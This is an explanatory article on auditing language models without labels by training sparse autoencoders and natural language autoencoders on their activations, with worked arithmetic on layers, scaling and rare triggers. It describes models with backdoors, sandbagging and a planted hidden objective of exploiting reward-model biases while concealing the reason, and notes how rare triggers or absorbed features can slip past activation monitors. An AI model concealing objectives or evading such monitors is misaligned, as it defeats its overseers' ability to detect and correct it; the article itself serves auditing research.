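# Self-supervised learning on a model's activations as a way to audit it without labels

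## What an audit without labels looks for, and what it works from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then on examples of good answers, which produces billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Testers mostly judge such a model by what it writes, but an audit goes further. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues use the term "alignment audit" for a systematic search for undesired objectives in a model that looks well behaved.

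Bad behaviour is hard to find because it may not appear on ordinary inputs. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) give the examples of backdoors (planted responses to a secret trigger), sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and censorship of particular topics. They point out that most detectors are designed for a behaviour specified in advance, and that many also need labelled examples of it. Self-supervised auditing tries to avoid both requirements. The auditor records the numbers that the model under audit (the target model) computes between input and output, and trains a second model on them without human labels. The auditor then looks in the result for behaviour that nobody had thought to check for.

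### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model, and the model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls these intermediate numbers "activations". Each activation is the vector at one layer for one token, so a 1,000-token conversation in Llama 3.1 8B produces 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers.

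Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each computes something and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule for layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

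h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector once attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added, which is why auditors usually record activations there: one vector holds contributions from the whole computation up to that point.

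It holds them as a sum, though, so the parts can't be read off directly. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions rather than examine single entries. A direction is a fixed set of 4,096 weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products gives a single number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction. If the model represents "this text is in French" along some direction, that number will be high on French text.

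### Why a linear probe needs labels

The standard way to find such a direction is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes an activation h and predicts a property y:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

For a yes-or-no property, W is a single direction, b shifts the cut-off, and g turns the total into a probability. The researcher collects activations, labels each one "French" or "not French", and adjusts W and b until the predictions agree with the labels. Probes take little compute to train and are hard to outperform when labels exist. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no tasks in which classifiers built on features learned without labels did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations.

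Training a probe means reducing the gap between its predictions and the labels, so it can't be done without labels, and an auditor who has never imagined a behaviour can't label examples of it. Peng and colleagues describe the difference in terms of inputs and outputs. A probe takes a concept as its input, whereas an auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs the concept as an output. Such a concept is "unknown" only in the sense that the auditor could not have named it beforehand, and it may be ordinary once someone points it out.

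An auditor can partly get around this by labelling a related property and hoping that the direction carries over. Barez and colleagues describe probes that caught a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted backdoor, although the probes' training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a similar probe, trained on misconceptions and correct statements, on models with a different kind of planted fault. It separated normal from faulty answers much less well. This approach depends on a good guess about the kind of behaviour. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activation, and later layers may never use it.

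### Learning from the activations alone

Self-supervised learning trains a network on answers that come from the data instead of human labels. *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (Gui, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which is to train the network on a "pretext task" whose right answers a program can generate automatically. The task matters only for the representation the network learns from it. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the designer need not know in advance what the representation will be used for. This makes the method suitable for an auditor, who doesn't know that in advance.

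Applied to activations, the recipe yields an encoder that gives each activation a new representation, its code. One coordinate of a code is a feature. Four families of training objective matter for auditing:

- Sparse dictionary learning rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, most often with a network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).
- Masked and denoising objectives hide or corrupt part of the data and train a network to restore it from the rest.
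- Contrastive objectives give similar codes to activations that belong together, such as two from the same passage, and different codes to activations that do not.
- Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use one language model to turn an activation into text and a second to turn the text back into the activation.

Gui and colleagues count an autoencoder as self-supervised because its target output is its own input, while Balestriero and colleagues distinguish self-supervised learning from older methods built on reconstruction. The wider definition is more useful for an audit, because the aim is to work without human labels.

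These objectives don't measure danger, or even whether a human can understand what the model learns. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, observe that an SAE's training loss would be just as low if no human could interpret its directions. They similarly object that when an activation is rebuilt through text, the text may contain enough information to identify the activation and still misdescribe what it does.

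For the methods that rebuild activations, the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. With ĥ for the reconstruction, h̄ for the mean activation and E for an average over many activations,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The numerator is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the denominator is the squared error of a baseline that always returns the mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, the baseline scores 0, and anything worse than the baseline scores below 0. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report values of 0.6 to 0.8 for their NLAs, so the NLAs' squared error is 20% to 40% of the baseline's.

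Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) calculates "explained variance" without subtracting the mean, so it measures the share of the activations' squared length that the reconstruction recovers. If the mean accounts for half of the average squared length, the lazy method scores 0.5 on this measure and 0 on FVE. A few tokens also have activations ten to a hundred times longer than any others, and these can dominate an average of squares. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* excludes tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the layer's median. This changed the score by less than 0.03 for four of its five models, but in the fifth, Qwen3-8B, the excluded tokens had accounted for most of the error.

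### Flagging, discovering and explaining

"Unsupervised auditing" covers three different jobs, and a method can be good at one and useless at another.

Flagging selects a few inputs for a human to read, using an anomaly score that measures how unusual each input's activations are. Johnston and colleagues trained two open models to answer correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" one. They fitted detectors only on easy Alice questions, then checked whether hard Bob questions scored as more unusual than hard Alice questions. Some detectors separated the two very well on some tasks, but none did so across all models and tasks. A flag can help an auditor decide which inputs to examine even if nobody understands the activation behind it.

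Discovery returns features instead of inputs. The auditor reads through the features the second model has learned and looks for any that shouldn't be there, such as a feature for secret instructions in a customer-service bot. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for this task.

Explanation means finding the cause of a behaviour that someone has already noticed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to turn its activations into text. The text suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led them to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing exercise that included an open-ended search. After the search, the organisers named one odd behaviour, a habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself,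 and asked what caused it and which other behaviours had the same cause.

### Unusual compared with what

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, a point x is anomalous when p⁺(x), the probability density of normal data at x, is at or below a threshold. What counts as an anomaly therefore depends on p⁺. For example, a mean daily temperature below freezing is anomalous in the Amazon rainforest but normal in Antarctica.

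An auditor has to choose a baseline for what counts as normal. It can be the target model's own activations, either on prompts the auditor trusts or on text in general, or it can be the activations of a reference model, a second model that the auditor takes as normal. This choice determines what can stand out. If a model puts chocolate into every recipe, the habit looks normal among its own recipes and shows up only in comparison with another model. A behaviour that occurs on very few prompts can stand out within a single model.

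Baselines also differ from test data for mundane reasons. In one of the datasets that Johnston and colleagues used, "true" was the right answer to over 99% of the easy questions that served as the baseline, and "false" was the right answer to over 99% of the hard test questions. Activations could differ from the baseline for that reason alone, even if no faulty rule was involved.

An unusual finding is not necessarily dangerous. Ruff and colleagues note that an anomaly may be a measurement error or, like a patient who survives a cancer for a very long time, the most informative case in the data. In the exercise that Marks and colleagues ran, two teams spent time investigating why the target model gave 2025 as the current year. It did so because many of its training documents were set in 2025. Some teams also searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the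 model kept adding in brackets. The figures contained no code, but the model's habit of adding them was a symptom of what the teams were looking for.

### A planted objective and a rare trigger

To find out whether an auditing method works, researchers need to test it on a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. A model deliberately trained to have such a behaviour is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. The model organism in that exercise is the one that appears most often in this field.

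Its behaviour concerns reward models. Developers commonly train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and a second model, the reward model, scores them in imitation of human judges. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models might have. One is a preference for recipes with chocolate, however inappropriate; another is a penalty for advising a user to see a doctor. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in stages:

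1. They continued its pretraining on synthetic documents, among them paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, that presented the 52 biases as established findings.
2. They trained it, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, to act on 47 of the biases, and held back the other 5.
3. They trained it to conceal the reason. One of the 47 was a supposed penalty for admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour, and the reinforcement learning included hostile questions designed to extract a confession.

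The 5 held-back biases justify the word "objective", because the model came to act on them too, though no training had rewarded it for doing so. It also acted on new biases that it read about in a news article in the prompt. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains that the only link between the 52 behaviours is the information that reward models score them highly. When the researchers left the documents out of training, the models showed much less of the behaviour.

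Three of the four teams that audited this model uncovered the objective, and all three had access to its training data. That access may have made the task unrealistically easy. About 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the pretraining sample, or 1 in 10,000, were synthetic documents that explicitly described the objective. With a real fault, the training data may contain no such documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since rebuilt the model organism on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They used the same documents but replaced the second stage with training on pairs of better and worse answers. After the concealment stage, their automated interrogator almost never got the model to confess.

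The organism shows its habits whenever somebody asks for a recipe, but many of the behaviours that worry auditors would be far rarer. An invented example shows why rare behaviours are difficult to find. Suppose the target model has a trigger state in which a secret cue makes it add a fixed vector to the residual stream at some layer. The state is on for 1 token in 100,000. When it is on, it carries 5% of the activation's variance, meaning that the squared length of the added vector is 5% of the denominator in the FVE formula.

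A training set of 100 million tokens then contains 1,000 tokens with the state on. Missing the state altogether lowers an autoencoder's FVE by only 0.05 × 0.00001, or 0.0000005. At an FVE of 0.8, the error from everything else is 400,000 times as large, so an auditor cannot tell from the score whether the autoencoder has captured the trigger. Total distance from the mean is also of little help. If the added vector is at right angles to the rest of the activation, it increases a typical distance by about 2.5%, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between tokens.

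The same state stands out, however, along its own direction. If the remaining variance were spread evenly over 4,096 directions (in real models it is much less even), each would carry about 0.024% of the total, and the trigger would push the activation about 14 standard deviations along one of them. A linear probe trained on a few dozen labelled examples would probably find that direction easily.

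## Choosing the activations to learn from

Without labels, an auditor can find such a direction only if the recorded activations contain it in a form the second model can learn. Before training, the auditor therefore has to choose which layer to record, which text to run through the target model, which tokens to keep, how many activations to collect and how to scale them. The reconstruction score often still looks good after a bad choice, so the auditor has to look for other signs of a problem.

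### Which layer

Most researchers record a single layer near the middle. Early layers are closely tied to individual words and the last layers to the choice of the next token, so the middle layers seem most likely to hold information about the situation as a whole. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, use the middle layer of two Llama models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, chose a layer 60% of the way through the model after comparing reconstruction and feature interpretability in pilot runs.

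Neither criterion tests whether a hidden objective is visible at that layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have the most direct evidence that the layer matters. They trained NLAs on the reward-model organism at a layer just before its midpoint, and as training went on, the NLAs' text increasingly mentioned reward-model bias. It sometimes named the invented Oxford study to which the synthetic documents attribute the 52 biases. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model used no such terms, though they often mentioned individual biases. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had likewise found an SAE feature for reward-model bias just before the midpoint and none at later layers.

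This may be because the organism uses the general idea at mid-depth and has turned it into a particular action, such as adding chocolate, by the later layers. Whatever the cause, an auditor who recorded only the later layer would have found only odd habits with nothing to connect them. The evidence comes from one organism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also picked the earlier layer because Lindsey's team had already found the feature there, a hint that an auditor of a new model would not have.

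Training at several depths is an obvious precaution, but it multiplies the compute needed. Luo and colleagues tried training a single model on all 16 layers of Llama 1B. They then measured the distance between the middle-layer activations it generated and real ones, where the best attainable score was 0.22. The all-layer model scored 0.66, against 0.55 for a model trained only on the middle layer. That is a fairly small loss for an auditor who doesn't know which layer to examine.

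### Which text

Generic web text is easy to get and covers many subjects. Luo and colleagues and Wu and Che both use FineWeb, a public collection of web pages prepared for training language models. A second model trained on activations from such text also transfers reasonably well to chatbots. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining documents, using the model as it was before chat training, and then applied the SAE to conversations with later versions.

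Luo and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of transfer by replacing activations in Llama 8B with reconstructions and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. The prediction loss rose by 0.198 in the base model and 0.222 in the chat version with an existing SAE, and by 0.051 and 0.086 with their own denoising model. These figures are averages, though, so a rare behaviour would barely affect them.

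Generic text may also never elicit the concept the auditor needs. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that investigate a model on their own, using chat, a search tool for training data, and interpretability tools. Trenton Bricken's team tested the agents on the reward-model organism. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the organism's own training data but failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked the synthetic documents.

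This result raises the worry that the successful SAE merely helped the auditor search for incriminating data. To interpret a feature, an auditor usually reads the passages on which it is most active. If the SAE's training text includes documents about reward-model bias, some features will probably respond to them, and the auditor will end up reading those documents. An ordinary text search could have found them without any activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the pretraining corpus and a search tool, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The SAE adds more than a text search only if the feature is also active while the organism answers something like a request for a recipe, because that connects the documents to the behaviour.

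A model with a real fault may have learned its objective from hints scattered across many texts, none of which states it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text, at the same layer. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, whereas the NLA's text named it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the NLA started as a copy of the model organism and so inherited whatever the organism had learned from the synthetic documents.

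The SAE's failure looks just like the failure at the later layer, with features for individual habits but none for their common cause. An auditor who sees this pattern can't tell from the features alone whether the layer or the text caused it, and has to change one at a time to find out.

The opposite approach is to train on text in which the target model misbehaves. Wu and Che planted three objectives in open models, including promoting an invented dessert brand. They removed the part of each activation that reference models could account for, then trained small SAEs on what remained, using a few hundred transcripts. In every run, the feature that best separated the planted behaviour from harmless controls was one for the planted objective. But Wu and Che already knew which prompts would bring out the behaviour. An auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't, and could use deployment transcripts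 instead, though the behaviour may be rare in them.

### Which tokens, and whether to average them

The usual choice is to keep every token except the first, which avoids guessing where the information is. The information can be spread very unevenly across tokens. In the reward-model organism, the NLA's mentions of reward-model bias appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Wu and Che trained on whole transcripts because the objective showed up in their models' answers. Subtracting the learned directions while the model wrote its answer removed the planted behaviour completely, but subtracting them only while it read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength.

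Sampling positions at random saves computation but can miss a brief signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each response to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, this method found less suspicion than the model had openly written down, because the written remarks took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If the signal is in 25 of a response's 2,500 tokens, a random sample of 50 misses it entirely about 60% of the time.

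An auditor can also average the activations over a span, such as a sentence or a paragraph, and train on the averages. Averaging suppresses what varies from token to token, so it makes a lasting state, such as a belief about who the user is, easier to detect and a brief one harder. Suppose the trigger from the earlier example, which moves an activation 14 standard deviations along its own direction, is on for one token in a span of 100. The average moves a hundredth as far, while the ordinary variation shrinks to about a tenth (if the tokens vary independently). The trigger now stands out by 1.4 standard deviations, and an auditor would probably overlook it. If the trigger is on for the whole span, averaging makes it up to ten times clearer, but the gain is smaller in practice because neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

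SAEs and the denoising model of Luo and colleagues normally learn from single tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) instead trains an SAE on 480 million sections of text, with one vector for each section, and the SAE's features behave like topics. But the vectors come from a separate model built to summarise text, so the result is only indirect evidence about what averaging a target model's own activations would do.

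### How many activations

How many activations an auditor needs depends on whether the goal is good reconstructions or trustworthy features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million. The paper also paired each feature with its best counterpart in the reference SAE, and counted a match only if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features matched at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

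Weakly matched features can be unrelated. One such match paired a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, in the small SAE with a feature for mathematical expressions and code in the reference. An auditor who intends to report a single feature as evidence should therefore train a second SAE on more data and check that the feature appears again.

Rare behaviours require even more activations. A state that is on for 1 token in 100,000 appears about 50 times in 5 million tokens and 10,000 times in a billion. Ghosh and colleagues tried selecting unusual activations instead of collecting more, using a procedure that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. The features usually scored better on an automated test of interpretability, but reconstruction got worse. The procedure also favoured long vectors, and at 5 million activations the average length was 29%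 above normal. It would do little to pick out activations containing the invented trigger, which makes an activation only about 2.5% longer.

Luo and colleagues took one billion tokens from FineWeb, in documents of up to 2,048 tokens, and used the middle-layer activation at every position except the first. They trained each model on one A100, a data-centre GPU released in 2020, and the longest run took 5.6 days. Storing a billion activations from Llama 8B would take about 8 terabytes at two bytes per number, so they used a fixed-size buffer instead. One process filled the buffer with new activations while another trained on them and then discarded them.

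| Source | Target model | Layer | Text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and two others | Near the middle | FineWeb | 5 to 500 million |
| Wu and Che | Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters together | 60% of the way through | FineWeb | 150 million |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama 1B and 8B | Middle | FineWeb | 1 billion |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o base model | Middle | Pretraining documents | 136 billion |

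NLAs take more compute than SAEs, both to train and to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the main training stage on Gemma 3 27B for a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Their NLAs also write about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to read every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor can run an SAE on every position but has to choose carefully where to use an NLA.

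### Massive activations and scaling

A few very long activations can distort the FVE, and almost all of their extra length comes from a handful of extreme entries, called massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how these arise. One or two early blocks add huge numbers to the same few entries, the residual stream carries them forward, and blocks near the end add the opposite numbers to cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, massive activations appear at layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers, so they are present in all the middle layers that auditors prefer.

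Massive activations carry very little information about the text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as nearly constant and located mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation. They work as built-in constants that help to direct attention, and they don't form in models that have explicit parameters for that purpose. An anomaly score based on the length of the activation vector would flag the start of every document.

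Unusually long activation vectors distort training as well as the score. A vector 50 times as long as the others has 2,500 times their squared length. If 1 token in 1,000 has such a vector, those tokens account for about 71% of the total squared length, and a network could reach an FVE of roughly 0.7 by learning one nearly constant vector.

Auditors have four main remedies, and can combine them:

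- **Filtering** removes the worst tokens. Ghosh and colleagues drop the first token and any activation more than ten times a reference length.
- **Unit-length scaling** divides each activation by its own length, so that every token counts about equally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this for their NLAs. It discards the length, which may itself carry information.
- **Standardisation** treats each entry separately. It replaces entry hᵢ with (hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, where μᵢ and σᵢ are that entry's mean and standard deviation over the training data. Luo and colleagues use it, so an entry with large values no longer outweighs the others.
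- **Whitening** also removes correlations between entries, so that every direction has the same variance. This makes quiet directions easier to learn, but it amplifies noise in them too.

Filtering before standardisation prevents rare extreme values from inflating the standard deviation. Suppose an entry normally has a standard deviation of 1 but reaches 1,000 on 1 token in 1,000. Its overall standard deviation is then about 32, so standardising without filtering shrinks the standard deviation of its ordinary values to about 0.03.

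*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that filtering the training data doesn't solve everything. On the Qwen 2.5 7B tokens that passed the filter, an SAE trained on filtered data failed to explain only 1.7% of the total variance, but 34% of the variance in what the paper calls content. Errors were far larger when the test included the tokens with long activation vectors that training had left out. An auditor should therefore report the error separately for ordinary tokens and for the entries without massive values.

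Bad scaling can also show up in the features. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard SAE with one that scores activations by direction instead of length. The two had the same overall FVE, but the standard SAE had 55,789 features with no counterpart in the other, and these mostly responded to length. About 86% of their activity fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, compared with 25% for a feature that doesn't depend on length. An auditor can run the same check on any dictionary before interpreting its features.

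## Sparse dictionary learning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a short list of directions, with a strength for each. An auditor might then see that an activation of 4,096 hard-to-interpret numbers is mainly "recipe" at strength 6 and "question from a child" at strength 2. The SAE learns the directions instead of being given them, and the case for expecting them to be meaningful rests on a hypothesis about how neural networks store information.

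### Superposition

An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number per token. Without a learned dictionary, a researcher can try to interpret each neuron directly by looking up the text on which it is most active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that this works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A well-known example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

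A leading explanation is superposition, which *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, only 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude. If a model stores its features along such directions, each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. When 50 features are active at equal strength, the disturbance to any one reading is about 11% of a feature's strength, which is tolerable, but with 2,000 active it rises to about 70%, which makes the readings nearly useless.

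Superposition works only if few features are active on any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore uses a dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions, and a code in which almost every entry is zero.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation h into a code z with M entries, one per feature:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

Here b is a learned centre, each row of W is a direction that detects one feature, c shifts the cut-offs, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions d₁ to d_M in proportion to the code:

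ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

M is large. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe an SAE as a set of linear probes with unknown labels. They also warn that the row of W that detects a feature may contain more than the feature, so the decoder's direction is the better guide to what the feature represents.

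With so many directions available, an unrestricted SAE could copy every activation perfectly and reveal nothing. The original remedy was to add an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, to the squared error:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

A larger λ sets more entries to zero. Designers fix each dictionary direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

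The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, a side effect that Jacquier and colleagues call shrinkage. If a single feature with a true strength of 5 accounts for an activation, and the SAE assigns it strength z, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE assigns a strength of 4.5. It also drops any feature whose true strength is below 0.5, so an auditor would miss signals that faint.

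TopK avoids this by keeping the k largest strengths for each token and setting the rest to zero, with no penalty on size. But it uses the same k for every token, however simple or complicated. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. For 4,000 tokens and k = 50, it keeps the 200,000 largest strengths across all the tokens, so a complicated token can use more than 50. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch. JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind's open Gemma Scope SAEs use, learns a separate threshold for each feature. Other designs keep the sparse code but change the training task, for example to predicting a masked or later activation, or add a contrastive term to the loss.

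Some features die during training. If TopK never selects a feature, the feature contributes nothing to any reconstruction and gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. The usual fix is an auxiliary loss that trains the strongest dead features to reconstruct the part of the activation the SAE missed, h − ĥ. Jacquier and colleagues used this fix to train SAEs with 8,192 features on image models, and between 0 and 260 features per SAE still never activated on the test images.

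### Exact reconstruction from the wrong feature

Neither the squared error nor the sparsity rule measures whether a feature matches something the model represents separately. Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and represents "the user wants a recipe" along (1, 0) and "the user is a child" along (0, 1). On one token both are present, at strengths 3 and 4, so the activation is (3, 4). The dictionary contains these two directions and a third, (0.6, 0.8), and the SAE can use only one feature. The third feature reconstructs the activation exactly, at strength 5, even though it combines two things the model represents separately.

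If only one feature can be used to reconstruct the activation (3, 4), the direction (1, 0) gives (3, 0), with a squared error of 16, and (0, 1) gives (0, 4), with a squared error of 9. The third direction, (0.6, 0.8), has strength 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) is exactly (3, 4). It is therefore chosen, although the true causes are the first two directions. An L1 penalty leads to the same choice without any limit on the number of features, since the penalty is 7λ for the true pair and 5λ for the third direction.

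A wrong direction can give a lower error than the true one even when the causes often appear separately. Suppose the dictionary has room for two directions and the data contain (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4) equally often. With one feature allowed per token, the true pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1), has a total squared error of 9, all from (3, 4). The pair (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) has an error of 5.76, all from (3, 0). If the SAE may use two features per token, the true pair reconstructs everything exactly, but the other pair still can't reconstruct (3, 0), because that would take a negative strength and the SAE doesn't allow one.

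The features an SAE learns depend on k, and nobody knows the right k for a language model. Even with the right k, an SAE can't separate two causes that always occur together in the same ratio. To tell them apart, an auditor needs text in which that ratio varies, or an experiment that changes one of them inside the model.

Real SAEs can also reconstruct activations equally well while learning clearly different features. Jacquier and colleagues added a small penalty on the strengths that TopK discards and measured how similar the images that most activate each feature are to one another. In one image model, the penalty raised this similarity score from 0.189 to 0.290, while the variance explained, the usual measure of quality, went from 0.659 to 0.658. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report a related problem in "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features".

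### Splitting, absorption and nested dictionaries

Enlarging the dictionary can replace a feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small SAE might have one feature for recipes, while a larger one might have separate features for soups, cakes and salads. The narrower features aren't wrong, but the evidence for a model's habit that affects all recipes is now spread across many of them.

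Absorption is more dangerous for an audit because it leaves unexpected gaps in when a general feature activates. Let r and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "recipe" and "chocolate", and suppose that chocolate appears only in recipes in the training text. A chocolate recipe then has the activation r + c. Representing it with separate recipe and chocolate features gives an L1 penalty of 2. If the dictionary instead has a unit-length direction along r + c, one feature at strength 1.41 can represent the same activation, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. Training can therefore add the recipe direction to the chocolate feature, so that the recipe feature stays off on chocolate recipes but still activates on all other recipes.

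An auditor might find a feature for "the assistant is misleading the user", confirm that it responds to a dozen kinds of lie, and use it as a monitor. The feature would still fail to activate on a particular hidden objective if a narrower feature had absorbed that case. David Chanin and colleagues, who named this problem feature absorption, studied it on features for a word's first letter, where the right answer is easy to check, unlike with a hidden objective.

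Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, were designed with absorption in mind. They order the features and require the first few to rebuild the activation without the rest. With nested groups of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < M, the reconstruction loss is

‖h − ĥ(m₁)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(m₂)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(M)‖²

where ĥ(m) uses only the first m features. If the smallest group has a recipe feature but no chocolate feature, the recipe feature must be active on chocolate recipes too, or the first term will be large. General features tend to settle in the early groups and specific ones in the later groups. The cost is some reconstruction quality, because the early features have to serve several dictionaries at once. Nesting also gives rare features no extra weight. A rare feature still has to earn a place in the outermost group by reducing the error.

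### Why a rare state gets no feature

The trigger state from the earlier example carries 5% of the variance when it is on, but it is on for only 1 token in 100,000, so a feature for it would raise the FVE by at most 5 in 10 million. An unimportant feature, perhaps for a style of punctuation, might carry only 0.1% of the variance when it is on but be on for 1 token in 100. It would raise the FVE by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. This is 20 times as much as the trigger feature adds, even though the punctuation feature is a fiftieth as strong, so the dictionary includes the punctuation feature instead.

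The difficulty is getting a trigger feature into the dictionary, not getting it selected as one of the k features allowed on each token. If it were in the dictionary, it would probably be among the strongest features whenever the state was on. But it has to be learned first, and the state appears on average only once in 25 batches of 4,000 tokens. Reviving dead features does little to help, because they are trained on the remaining error, which also comes mostly from ordinary text. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise expect the reconstruction loss to favour frequent topics.

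A larger dictionary has room for less valuable features. If the features' contributions to the FVE sum to at most 1, fewer than 2 million features can each contribute more than 5 in 10 million. By this rough estimate, a perfectly trained dictionary of 2 million features would have room for the trigger.

| Feature | Tokens on which it is on | Variance it carries when on | Gain in FVE | Dictionary size that guarantees room |
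|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, ordinary text | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.0000005 | 2 million |
| Punctuation style, ordinary text | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| Trigger, targeted text | 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.0005 | 2,000 |

Real training falls short of this ideal, and a dictionary of that size is also slow to review. At a minute per feature, one person would need almost four years without a break to read 2 million features. Automatic labelling is faster, but an auditor would still have to recognize the trigger's label as suspicious among 2 million others.

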